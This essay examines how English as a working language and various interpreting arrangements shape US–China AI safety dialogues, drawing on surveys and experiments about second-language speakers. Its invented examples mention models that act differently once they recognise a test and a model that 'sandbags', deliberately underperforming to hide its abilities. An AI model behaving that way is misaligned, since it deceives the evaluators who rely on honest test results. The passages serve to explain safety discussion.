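# English as the Working Language of International AI Safety Talks, and the Limits of Human and Machine Interpreting

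## The talks and the ways they handle language

In international AI safety talks, scientists and policy experts from different countries discuss the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could do and how governments and companies might prevent it. Chinese and American experts are the main participants in most of these talks, because their two countries build most of the leading systems. The talks are usually unofficial, and much of the discussion seems to be in English. When it is, English is the working language, meaning the language in which people conduct the meeting and draft its texts. Anyone who grew up speaking another language then takes part in a second language, however fluent they are. The alternative is interpreting, which renders speech live into another language ("translation" refers to written text).

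Organisers publish who came to these meetings and what they concluded, and very little about how people talked to each other.

### Track II and the Chatham House Rule

Diplomats call talks between governments Track I. A Track II dialogue is a meeting of experts from different countries who have no official mandate and speak only for themselves. They may be professors, think-tank researchers, retired officers or former officials. They cannot sign anything or make commitments on a government's behalf.

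R. David Edelman, a former US official who spent seven years in a Track II, or unofficial, dialogue, argued for such talks in the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recorded alongside a UN conference. He said officials rarely have time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies. Outside experts do, and they can look for places where two countries' policies might overlap while "governments have total deniability in the outcomes". Edelman conceded that Track II can never claim better access than Track I, the official talks. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, gave that weakness more weight at a panel covered in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He said an official dialogue matters because it shows approval from the top in Beijing.

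Many unofficial meetings keep remarks unattributed under the Chatham House Rule, devised in 1927 by the London institute Chatham House. Participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, the speaker's organisation, or who else attended. A retired general can then suggest a concession, or a company scientist admit that a test went badly, without the press reporting it as the position of their country or employer. People can also change their minds between sessions without facing public criticism.

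Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may repeat what they heard but may not reveal who said it. A professor from Beijing could hear an American proposal in English and describe it weeks later, in Chinese, to an official who doesn't know who made it and so can't ask them what a particular word meant. This is an inference from how the Rule works; no published case from AI talks documents it.

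### The main unofficial dialogues

*International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concentrates on meetings that include at least American and Chinese institutions and address catastrophic risks from highly advanced "misaligned" systems, whose aims diverge from what people intended. The best-known such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), brings together senior computer scientists, including three winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest prize: Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal.

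The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, an overview from the research organisation FAR.AI, places the second in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, where participants recommended red lines that AI developers should not cross. A meeting in Venice then addressed how to enforce those red lines. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* dates it to 6–8 September 2024 and reports that the computer scientists worked alongside governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. The Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI, hosted the meeting. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a fourth meeting, on misalignment, in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025.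 London has also hosted the series.

IDAIS is less secretive than the Chatham House Rule would require, because it names the people who sign its joint statements, though it doesn't disclose who argued for what. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) defends the format, arguing that scientists talking to scientists can take some of the politics out of the subject.

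The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run an older dialogue, on AI in national security, since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, count 14 rounds up to June 2026. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written in the spring of 2024, describes how the two sides met regularly and discreetly in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. The ninth round took place in Munich on 18 February 2024. By then the two teams had agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and had begun a glossary of AI terms.

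In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping announced the same principle about nuclear weapons. The unofficial talks had reached it first, but the governments had also met officially by then, and outsiders cannot tell how much each channel influenced the announcement. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague in the dialogue, described its progress as "very jagged," because some rounds seem to achieve nothing and then one makes a lot of progress.

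### The official channel

Biden and Xi endorsed a government dialogue on AI on 15 November 2023, and officials held the first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. Hass called the meeting "shambolic". He said neither side had done the diplomatic groundwork and each arrived with its own idea of the agenda, but he did not mention language.

No second meeting followed for two years. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to restart the talks during Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected them to start within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. On 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry announced that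 the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade consultations. "First" means first under the trade mechanism, since the Geneva meeting came earlier. Two days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a standing dialogue, a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents, and a next round in November.

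As of early December 2026, it is unclear whether that round took place. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the dialogue to cover how each country tests advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, Bessent said the main AI result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The article does not mention a separate meeting of the AI dialogue. Gilad Abiri's 24 November column in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) (roughly, "The China–US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), still described the round as due that month. The two countries have agreed to the channel, officials have used it at least once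 since May, and the leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### Who does the work under each arrangement

At formal United Nations meetings, a delegate may speak any of the six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), and staff interpreters interpret the speech into the other five. The organiser of a Track II dialogue has no such service and must choose and pay for an arrangement.

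An invented exchange on a real topic shows what the choice involves. At the Brookings panel, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposed that the United States and China compare notes on testing systems that may behave differently once they recognise a test. Suppose an American researcher reports that a new model failed only 4 of 100 sabotage tests, but that in 20 of the other runs it seemed to know it was being tested. A Chinese researcher asks, 那些样本你们是剔除了，还是算作通过了？ ("Did you throw those runs out, or count them as passes?") The failure rate is 4% (4 in 100) if the 20 runs count as passes, but 5% (4 in 80) if they are thrown out, which also leaves the researchers with less evidence than they thought.

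If the meeting is in English only, the American talks as she would at home. The Chinese researcher has to follow her in a second language, put his question into English and ask it before the conversation moves on. This arrangement costs nothing and causes no delay, but he does all the language work, and if he mishears "20 other runs", nobody may notice.

In consecutive interpreting, the American says a few sentences and stops, and the interpreter, who has been taking notes, translates them into Chinese. The Chinese researcher then asks his question in Chinese and waits while the interpreter puts it into English. Everything takes about twice as long, and the American has to remember to pause, but anyone in the room who knows both languages hears both versions and can object to a bad translation.

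In simultaneous interpreting, the interpreter translates while the speaker is still talking, usually from a soundproof booth. She hears the American through headphones and speaks Chinese into a microphone a few seconds behind. The Chinese researcher listens through an earpiece, and the American needs one too when the researcher asks his question. The meeting keeps close to its normal pace if people talk one at a time and into their microphones. The organiser has to hire equipment and, for all but short sessions, at least two interpreters who take turns. Someone listening to the Chinese version hears little of the original English, so errors are harder to catch than in consecutive interpreting.

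Whispered interpreting needs no booth. The interpreter sits beside one or two listeners and interprets the American's remarks in a low voice as she speaks. This suits a meeting held in English with a couple of guests who need help. It works badly in the other direction. When the Chinese researcher has a question, either he asks it in English or the interpreter waits for him to finish and then says it aloud in English, which is consecutive interpreting again.

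A third language may require relay interpreting, where one interpreter works from another's rendering instead of the original speech. Suppose a French speaker joins the talks and no interpreter works from Chinese into French. One interpreter puts the question into English, and a second translates the English into French. If the first leaves something out or changes the meaning, the second has no way of knowing. If the English comes out as "Did you throw those runs out?", the French speaker never learns that there was another possible meaning. Meetings in two languages don't need relay, so it matters more at the UN than in a purely Chinese–American meeting.

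Each person can also speak their own language without an interpreter. The American reports in English, the Chinese researcher asks questions in Chinese, and each understands the other. Everyone has to follow technical sentences in a second language, though not produce them, so the arrangement fails if even one American knows no Chinese. In that case, an interpreter can translate only the Chinese researcher's questions. The researcher still listens to the English directly but does not have to compose questions in English under time pressure, which is harder than listening, and the interpreter has much less to do.

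### What organisers have published

The organisers' announcements of the IDAIS meetings list venues, participants and conclusions, but not the working language or whether interpreters were present. The closest clue is a press release from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, which prints the first joint statement under the heading "English statement". The heading suggests that there is a version in another language, but it describes only the finished text. The scientists could have discussed the statement in either language or both.

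Brookings and Tsinghua have disclosed the places, funders and number of rounds of their talks, but neither appears to have published the language of the sessions. Both address outside readers in English, and Xiao and colleagues wrote their 2026 volume in it. This is consistent with English sessions, but a Tsinghua scholar may well write in English for foreign readers and still speak Chinese in the sessions. The glossary is better evidence of how the talks handled language. Brookings explained in 2024 that the two teams decided they needed one so that each could understand exactly what the other meant by a term. This is first-hand evidence that vocabulary needed work in an AI dialogue, even among people who had by then been meeting for more than four years.

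In formal diplomacy, each delegation normally speaks its own language and brings its own interpreter. The official talks in Geneva may well have followed that custom, but neither government has described the arrangement there or at the talks in September 2026.

The United States and China have published different names for the same dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". Xinhua called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence that same day. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent still said "SI", while Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as speaking of AI. An interpreter at the next round will have to decide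 whether to translate an American "SI" as 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for AI, or as 超级智能, which researchers use for a machine far more capable than any human.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on what the November round should cover, argues that the two governments must first agree which situations count as a "major risk" and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. Otherwise, according to the commentary, they cannot coordinate on anything that follows.

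## Why talks default to English and whom that admits

Most scientists who join these talks already work in English. The main machine learning conferences use it, and *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) describes it as still the predominant language of scientific publication. A researcher in Beijing who wants colleagues abroad to read a result writes it up and presents it in English, often at NeurIPS, one of the field's three leading conferences. Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* described Chinese researchers and companies as "front and center" at the NeurIPS meeting in San Diego.

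Another large conference, run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, scheduled its 2017 meeting over Chinese New Year and found that it needed researchers from China too much to keep the date. According to Zhang (2017), in *China's Artificial-Intelligence Boom*, an article in The Atlantic, the association moved the meeting by a week and to another city. It accepted nearly as many papers from China as from the United States, but still held the meeting in English.

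An organiser who invites such people to a safety dialogue can assume a common language and doesn't need to hire interpreters. In a three-day dialogue with six hours of discussion a day, consecutive interpreting would take up about nine of the 18 hours. Simultaneous interpreting would save that time but cost money. Organisers of AI safety dialogues don't appear to have published their reasons for choosing a language, so this explanation is an inference from how the field works.

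### Choosing people for their English

Oliver Guest, Michael Aird and Fynn Heide give the most direct advice on this point in their October 2023 IAPS guide for organisers. They start from the view that AI experts, including those in China, often know English well. They base this on the language of the big conferences, an account of one cross-cultural AI workshop and the general spread of English, none of which measures how well Chinese AI experts speak it.

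They suggest that organisers could select partly for "particularly fluent English", but concede that this might exclude "some otherwise promising participants". In a footnote, they add that some talented people lack advanced English and may already be shut out of conferences. As an alternative, they suggest bringing interpreters, preferably ones who know machine learning, but warn that waiting for a translation adds friction to a conversation. They also recommend glossaries.

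Guest, Aird and Heide acknowledge having had limited experience with safety dialogues, and they cite no dialogue that selected people by fluency and then examined the result. Heide was soon in a position to apply their advice. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop the first IDAIS meeting, held that same month, and later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide* lists Heide as the Forum's executive director. The Forum runs the IDAIS series but doesn't appear to have published how it picks participants, so outsiders can't tell whether it considers their English.

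Suppose an organiser has ten places for Chinese participants and wants people who can argue in English without help. A professor with an American doctorate and a think-tank scholar who flies to Washington twice a year would easily qualify. An engineer who has spent her career in Hangzhou may read English papers every day and still be unable to take part in a fast argument. The same could be true of someone who drafts technical standards in Chinese for Chinese companies.

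The meeting can lose technical detail when an engineer stays home because of her English. If the earlier exchange about sabotage tests were reversed, the Chinese side would present the results and an American would ask what happened to the 20 suspicious runs. The engineer who ran the tests would know, but in her absence her director would have to answer from memory or promise to check. This too is inference, since no published study of AI talks compares people who were invited with people who weren't.

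Fluency can also conflict with another of the guide's criteria, good connections to the groups the dialogue hopes to influence. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* (2026), finds a persistent tension in the Chinese system. The people best placed to engage with Americans often lack real power, while those who have it often lack the experience or inclination to engage with foreigners.

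Sheehan's clearest case is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which writes and enforces most of the country's binding AI rules and tests models before release. He describes it as focused largely on domestic matters and, as far as he knows, it has little experience discussing technical or regulatory questions with foreign officials. TC260, a standards body under the agency, has a new working group on AI safety, which he expects to become important to how the Chinese state understands the risks of the most advanced models.

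Sheehan doesn't mention English. A domestic remit or a lack of political permission could keep these people from meeting foreigners even if they spoke perfect English. Serving officials couldn't represent their governments in Track II talks, however good their English. Governments choose their own delegates for official talks, and the Cyberspace Administration was part of the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024. The need for fluent English probably matters most for people between these two groups, such as staff of standards bodies, testing laboratories and companies, who could attend in a personal capacity if invited.

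### Where Chinese AI researchers trained

Data on DeepSeek give a rough idea of how many people such a filter might affect. DeepSeek is the Chinese developer whose R1 model unsettled American assumptions about AI leadership in January 2025. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace the institutional affiliations of everyone credited on the company's first five papers. They added two more papers in a June 2026 Hoover Institution essay, *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*.

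| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations have no recorded tie to an institution outside China. Of the 49 in the 2025 data who went to the United States, 31 spent only one year there. An organiser looking for people with at least two years in the United States would find only 18 of the 201, or 9%.

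An affiliation is a poor measure of spoken English, however. English is a compulsory subject in Chinese schools, and some people who have never worked abroad speak it very well. The records may also understate or overstate experience abroad. A researcher who took a master's degree in London but published nothing there could appear as purely Chinese-trained. The current employers listed for DeepSeek authors include Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which may mean that the catalogue has merged some people who share a name. DeepSeek is also only one company, and its authors include data annotators and compliance staff as well as researchers. The figures show that a large domestically trained group exists, but not how many of its members would struggle in an English-language meeting.

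They also suggest why organisers might not notice whom they are missing. In 2025 the authors with American experience averaged 2,168 citations each, about twice the average for all the authors whose records Zegart and Johnston could examine. They were still the most cited group in 2026. An organiser who invites prominent researchers will tend to get people with international experience without asking about their English. Yet ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers have had only Chinese affiliations. People who worked that closely on a leading model would be useful in a discussion of its risks.

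### The same names

If few people qualify for these talks, the same ones should attend repeatedly, and to some extent they do. FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese ambassador to the United Kingdom, as a signatory at Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed at the first three meetings.

Some people also appear in more than one forum. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the report that accompanied a scientific exchange on AI safety that May, lists Andrew Yao and Xue Lan on its steering committee. Both have taken part in IDAIS. Sheehan also names them among the important figures in China's AI Safety and Development Association, which groups existing institutions and is the country's rough counterpart to a national AI safety institute. Senator Bernie Sanders invited Xue and Zeng as Chinese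 experts to a public discussion of AI safety, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (2026).

English is only one possible reason for this. Organisers would want a scientist of Yao's standing whatever languages he spoke. Some also keep the same people on purpose. Brookings (2025) described its dialogue with Tsinghua as one between "consistent teams", and the IAPS paper notes that repeated meetings can build stronger relationships but fewer new ones. Western participants recur too. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark have both taken part in IDAIS and sit on the Singapore steering committee, and a shortage of fluent English speakers can't explain why Western organisers keep inviting them.

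Participants have written more about which professions are missing from the talks than about language. Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, observed that most participants in recent Track II talks on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or people from industry. Sun was well placed to know, as a fellow at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings. Foreign policy specialists are more likely than engineers to use spoken English at work, so selection for fluency could explain some of this imbalance. But Xu and Sun don't blame English, and a dialogue about national security would attract foreign policy and military professionals in any language.

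The official talks had a similar problem. According to Geopolitechs, some Americans complained privately after the 2024 Geneva meeting that the Chinese delegation leaned heavily towards diplomats and general policy officials. Beijing had chosen that delegation. With interpreters, organisers could invite more engineers, but someone still has to want them there and their employers have to let them attend.

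### Who can read whose work

English gives the Chinese side one advantage. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, told Zhang in 2017 that China had a fairly deep awareness of what was happening in the English-speaking world, but "the opposite is not true". After an international meeting in Barcelona, he saw write-ups of the talks circulate in Chinese right away but never found any in English. He also complained that Baidu's advances in machine translation and speech recognition got much less publicity than similar work by Google and Microsoft.

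Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his ChinAI newsletter, had the same impression two years later. The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) quotes his view that most Chinese researchers can read English, and that Chinese translations of major Western developments appear almost at once, while little is translated from Chinese into English. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues are more cautious about the Chinese side, writing that many leading Asian AI scholars are fluent in English but "many are not". They add that a far smaller share of Western researchers are fluent in Mandarin or Japanese. None of these writers gives a count.

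Because of this asymmetry, it is likely that a Chinese participant in a meeting has read the Americans' papers, while most of the Americans know Chinese work only through translations and summaries and so depend on a translator's choices. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues trace one example. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of becoming, by 2030, 世界主要人工智能创新中心. Chinese has no words for "a" and "the", so an English translator has to decide between "a primary AI innovation center of the world" and "the world's primary AI innovation center". Some translators chose the second. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, then told an audience that the Chinese government had said it would "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030.

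The first reading allows for several leading countries, and the second for only one. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues had help with the phrase from participants in a July 2019 workshop they held on trust between cultures, with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. The workshop was comparable to AI safety talks, though it covered AI ethics and governance in general. Some of the people there could read the original and explain what it meant. If every Chinese participant has to be fluent in English, some of the people who know such documents best, because they helped to write them, may be absent.

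The asymmetry is probably smaller now than when Ng described it. Translation software lets an American who knows no Chinese read a new Chinese regulation the day it comes out, but that reader still has to know the regulation exists and can't easily check a doubtful phrase. Some American specialists read the originals. One participant in Track II exchanges on AI, who writes Geopolitechs, was "genuinely impressed" in 2026 by how deeply some American experts understood Chinese AI policy. But people who join a China dialogue are likely to know more about China than most American AI researchers.

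### English as a neutral choice

Talks where everybody speaks English need no interpreters, so the case for English gets stronger as more countries join. If speakers of Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean, French and Arabic all used their own languages, the organiser would have to cover 30 directions of interpreting, from each of the six languages into the other five. With two interpreters in a booth for each language, that would take 12 interpreters, and many exchanges would still need relay.

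English is also fair between some participants. A Japanese scientist and a Korean scientist are unlikely to know each other's languages, and when they speak English, both are using a second language. A meeting in Chinese would exclude most of the Japanese, French and Arabic speakers, along with the Americans. People who learned English for their jobs have already done much of the work needed to take part, and no other language would let so many AI researchers talk to each other directly.

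Using English favors the Americans, who already speak it, over the scientists who have to learn it. Learning it is also easier for a French speaker, whose language shares its alphabet and much of its vocabulary, than for an Arabic or Chinese speaker.

Inviting people from more countries may make a meeting look less balanced to the Chinese participants. The IAPS paper favours including third countries, partly because it makes the event feel less like a contest between two powers. But it notes that, apart from the United States and China, India is the only one of the ten countries that have produced the most AI research that is not a clear US ally. A dialogue that recruits for expertise will therefore tend to add people from America's allies, and the paper warns that this could feel skewed against China. The warning is about politics, but using the American side's language could add to that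 impression.

Choosing a neutral place doesn't settle which language to use either. Guest, Aird and Heide suggest Singapore, which has fairly good relations with both powers. English is the main language of government and universities there, although Mandarin is also an official language. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend that the large AI conferences rotate between continents, partly because this would encourage organisers to run them in more than one language. A safety dialogue that already moves between countries could also use more than one language, for instance by paying for Chinese interpreting when it meets in Shanghai.

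A two-sided dialogue, such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua, has no Japanese or French speakers for whom English would be a compromise. The case for using English there is that it is cheap and quick, and that the Chinese participants can speak it while most of the Americans probably can't speak Chinese.

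## What a second language costs in live technical discussion

A Chinese researcher whose English is good enough to get invited still has to use it at the speed of the meeting. Nobody appears to have published a study of how second-language speakers do in AI safety talks. The closest evidence comes from surveys of scientists, from companies whose teams work in English, and from laboratory experiments.

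In an invented debate, an American describes a chemistry test on which a new model did worse than expected and adds, at normal speed, "so we can't rule out that the model sandbags." A model sandbags when it deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. A Chinese researcher is doubtful because her laboratory once traced a similar drop to the way a model formatted its answers. She has to hear the sentence, understand the claim, put her objection into English, find a moment to say it, and sound as confident as her evidence allows.

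### Hearing and understanding the claim

In fast American speech, "can't" often loses its final t, so "we can't rule out" and "we can rule out" differ mainly in a vowel. Americans rarely notice the difficulty. A second-language listener may have to guess from context, which helps little here because both versions make sense.

In *Impact of Language Barriers on Trust Formation in MNTs*, Tenzer, Pudelko and Harzing (2013) report mistakes of this kind in multinational teams (MNTs) at three German carmakers. They interviewed 90 people in and around 15 teams, most of which worked in English. A Japanese team member said that some people miss the word "not" and understand the opposite of what the speaker meant. An American recalled how hard the team had to work to settle whether a policy said "must" or "should". The researchers picked teams with many first languages, where they expected trouble,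 so the interviews show how such mistakes happen but not how often.

Negative questions can lead English speakers to misunderstand the answer. If an American asks, "You didn't throw those runs out?", a Japanese speaker may answer "Yes", meaning "You're right, we didn't." The American may well conclude that the runs were thrown out. Chinese speakers may answer the same way.

Accents also make listening harder. A listener who follows Americans easily may struggle with a French or Japanese colleague's English, and Americans have to get used to everyone else's accents. *Listening Effort Across Non-Native and Regional Accents* (2025), which measured effort through listeners' pupils, builds on earlier findings that non-native accents take more effort to understand, even when listeners understand them correctly. A listener working hard to make out the words has less attention left for deciding whether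 the claim is true.

The best figures on comprehension are for reading. In *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023) asked 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities how long they took to read their last English-language paper. Among those who had published only one paper in English, people from countries with moderate English proficiency (Bolivia, Spain and Ukraine) took 47% longer than native speakers, and people from countries with low proficiency (Bangladesh, Japan and Nepal) took 91% longer. Experienced researchers still needed extra time, especially those from the low-proficiency countries. The non-native speakers also estimated that they would read the same paper in their own language faster than native English speakers read it in English, so the delay comes from the English and not from weaker reading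 or science.

The survey relied on people's memories and included no Chinese or American scientists, so its percentages don't apply directly to a US–China meeting. A slow reader can take the extra hour, but in a live discussion a listener who needs three more seconds to understand "can't rule out" misses the start of the next sentence.

Tenzer, Pudelko and Zellmer-Bruhn (2021), in *The impact of language barriers on knowledge processing in multinational teams*, distinguish evident language barriers, which reduce participation, from hidden ones, which impair how a team makes sense of what it hears. An organiser who selects for fluent English, as the previous section described, removes most of the evident barriers. The hidden ones probably remain, because fluent speakers can misunderstand each other without noticing.

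### Composing a reply and getting a turn

In Chinese, the researcher could raise her objection without thinking about the wording. In English, she has to remember the term for a formatting problem and work out how to disagree without sounding rude, all while still listening. People in conversation usually reply within a fraction of a second because they plan what to say before the other person finishes. By the time her sentence is ready, another American may have asked about something else. She can then either bring the discussion back to the chemistry test or drop her objection.

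In the survey by Amano and colleagues, scientists from countries with moderate English proficiency reported spending 94% more time than native speakers preparing a talk in English, and those from low-proficiency countries 38% more. The extra time evidently doesn't depend only on a country's average level of English. The gap was no smaller for experienced researchers. Despite this preparation, over 65% of early-career scientists from low-proficiency countries often or always found it hard to explain their work confidently in English.

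About 30% of the early-career Japanese and Spanish scientists said they often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half often or always avoided giving talks. People at AI safety dialogues are mostly well past that stage, so fewer of them will be this reluctant. But the survey reached only scientists who had already published in English and were mostly still active in research, so it missed many of those who gave up. It also dates from 2021, and a researcher can now ask an AI model to correct a script or suggest answers to likely questions. That probably makes preparation easier, but it doesn't help much when she thinks of an objection while someone else is speaking.

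Second-language speakers took fewer turns than native speakers in a study by Li, Yuan and colleagues (2018), which counted speaking turns in 51 teams of two Americans and two Chinese. The Chinese members' share was 5.8 percentage points lower than the Americans', or roughly 22% each against 28%, even after the researchers allowed for age, sex, cultural values, skill at the task and rated English. The remaining gap may come from different habits about interrupting, or the English ratings may have missed how quickly people could put a sentence together.

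The same experiment offers some evidence that time pressure matters. In the 24 teams that talked face to face, people with better English took more of the turns. In the 27 teams that typed, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Someone who types can look at a sentence before sending it and doesn't have to wait for a gap in the conversation. Tenzer and Pudelko (2016), in *Media Choice in Multilingual Virtual Teams*, found that multilingual teams chose their means of communication differently from single-language teams, largely because of the mental load of using a foreign language.

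The participants were about 26 years old on average and worked on one task for about 47 minutes. A professor who has chaired international conferences for 20 years is less likely to wait for a gap in the conversation, and a chair can invite someone to speak. Similar counts don't seem to exist for AI safety talks, or for multilingual scientific bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The organizers of a dialogue could make their own counts without recording what anyone said.

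### What listeners conclude about the speaker

People who say little also tend to look less expert. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, team members who took more turns seemed more competent to the others, even when the researchers controlled for the quality of what they said and how well they had done on the task alone. Individual scores barely correlated with how much people talked (−0.01) or how competent they seemed (0.08). Teams that recognised who was competent did better.

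At the German carmakers, a Japanese employee described a countryman who gave precise technical answers in Japanese, but whose German colleagues complained that his English was bad and that he took too long to explain himself in meetings. Tenzer, Pudelko and Harzing found this kind of misjudgement in all 15 teams. The most fluent people made it most often, while those who struggled with the language were more forgiving. A German developer had dismissed five or six quiet teammates as people someone had just sent along, and only later wondered whether they were quiet because of the language.

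The problem was smaller in technical development, where people could show each other drawings. AI researchers can put a graph or code on the screen, so a quiet engineer may get a fairer hearing in a session on test results than in one on the wording of a joint statement. Participants also often know one another's papers, so they don't have to rely on the conversation alone.

Knowing a colleague's work before a meeting helps less if you know only the English papers. In *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap* (2025), Amano and colleagues counted publications by the 908 scientists they had studied earlier. At an average career length, non-native speakers had published about a third fewer papers in English than comparable native speakers. When the count included papers in other languages, the gap disappeared for scientists from countries with low English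 proficiency and reversed for those from countries with moderate proficiency. An American who looks up only a Chinese colleague's English publications before a meeting could therefore underestimate her.

Whether an accent also makes people less believable is much less certain. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?*, Lev-Ari and Keysar (2010) played 28 Americans 45 trivia statements, such as that a giraffe can go without water longer than a camel. Some speakers were native, and others had mild or heavy accents. The listeners knew that the speakers were only reading what the experimenter had written. They marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Native speakers averaged 7.59 cm, mildly accented speakers 6.95 and heavily accented speakers 6.84, so both accented groups scored lower than native speakers by about 5% of the line.

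Lev-Ari and Keysar argue that listeners mistake the effort of understanding for doubt about the statement. In their second experiment, they warned 27 new listeners about this. The mild accent then made no difference, but statements in a heavy accent still scored about half a centimetre lower.

Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. A 2021 experiment with 220 British listeners found it for Polish-accented English. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, repeated that experiment with the same recordings and 216 British listeners, and found no effect of accent on belief or comprehension. These listeners may not have found the Polish speakers hard to follow, in which case the theory wouldn't predict disbelief.

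This explanation fits less well with the Italian experiment in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024). People tend to believe a statement more when they have heard it before, and the researchers expected a foreign accent to weaken this tendency. They used 20 speakers with strong accents from 16 countries and found no such effect, although 60 listeners is a small sample. They also list two earlier failures to replicate the 2010 result. In *Compensation In Accent Perception* (Kuyucu, Kanero and Bagci, 2026), 137 participants even rated speakers with non-standard accents as more truthful, apparently because those speakers seemed warmer.

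An accent probably has little effect on whether a single statement is believed. It may matter more when people judge the speaker. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of hiring and found that candidates with standard accents seemed more employable. But experts who have met several times know more about each other than an employer knows about a stranger. For a newcomer to a dialogue, speaking English slowly and speaking rarely are likely to be bigger handicaps than an accent.

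### How a hedge gets lost

The American's sentence about sandbagging is a claim about the test. It means that the score was low, that there are several possible reasons, and that nobody has yet worked out which apply. A listener who misses a few sounds or words hears a claim about the model instead.

| What the listener takes home | What it means | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| "We can't rule out that the model sandbags" | The test leaves the question open | Ask for a better test |
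| "The model sandbags" | The developer has caught the model hiding an ability | Stop trusting its scores |
| "We can rule out that the model sandbags" | The developer has eliminated that explanation | Look for another cause |

The Chinese researcher can lose the hedge even if she hears every word. "Sandbags" is the unusual word in the sentence, so it is the one she thinks about and writes down. A full Chinese version would be 不能排除模型故意藏拙的可能, literally "cannot exclude the possibility that the model deliberately hides its ability". The hedge is split between the beginning and the end, and in quick notes she may keep only the middle, 模型故意藏拙, "the model deliberately hides its ability".

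Two weeks later she briefs an official from those notes. He comes away believing that an American company has a model that deceives its testers. Because of the Chatham House Rule, he can't check this with the speaker. If the claim then comes up in the official channel, an American delegate will truthfully deny it, and the denial will look like a cover-up.

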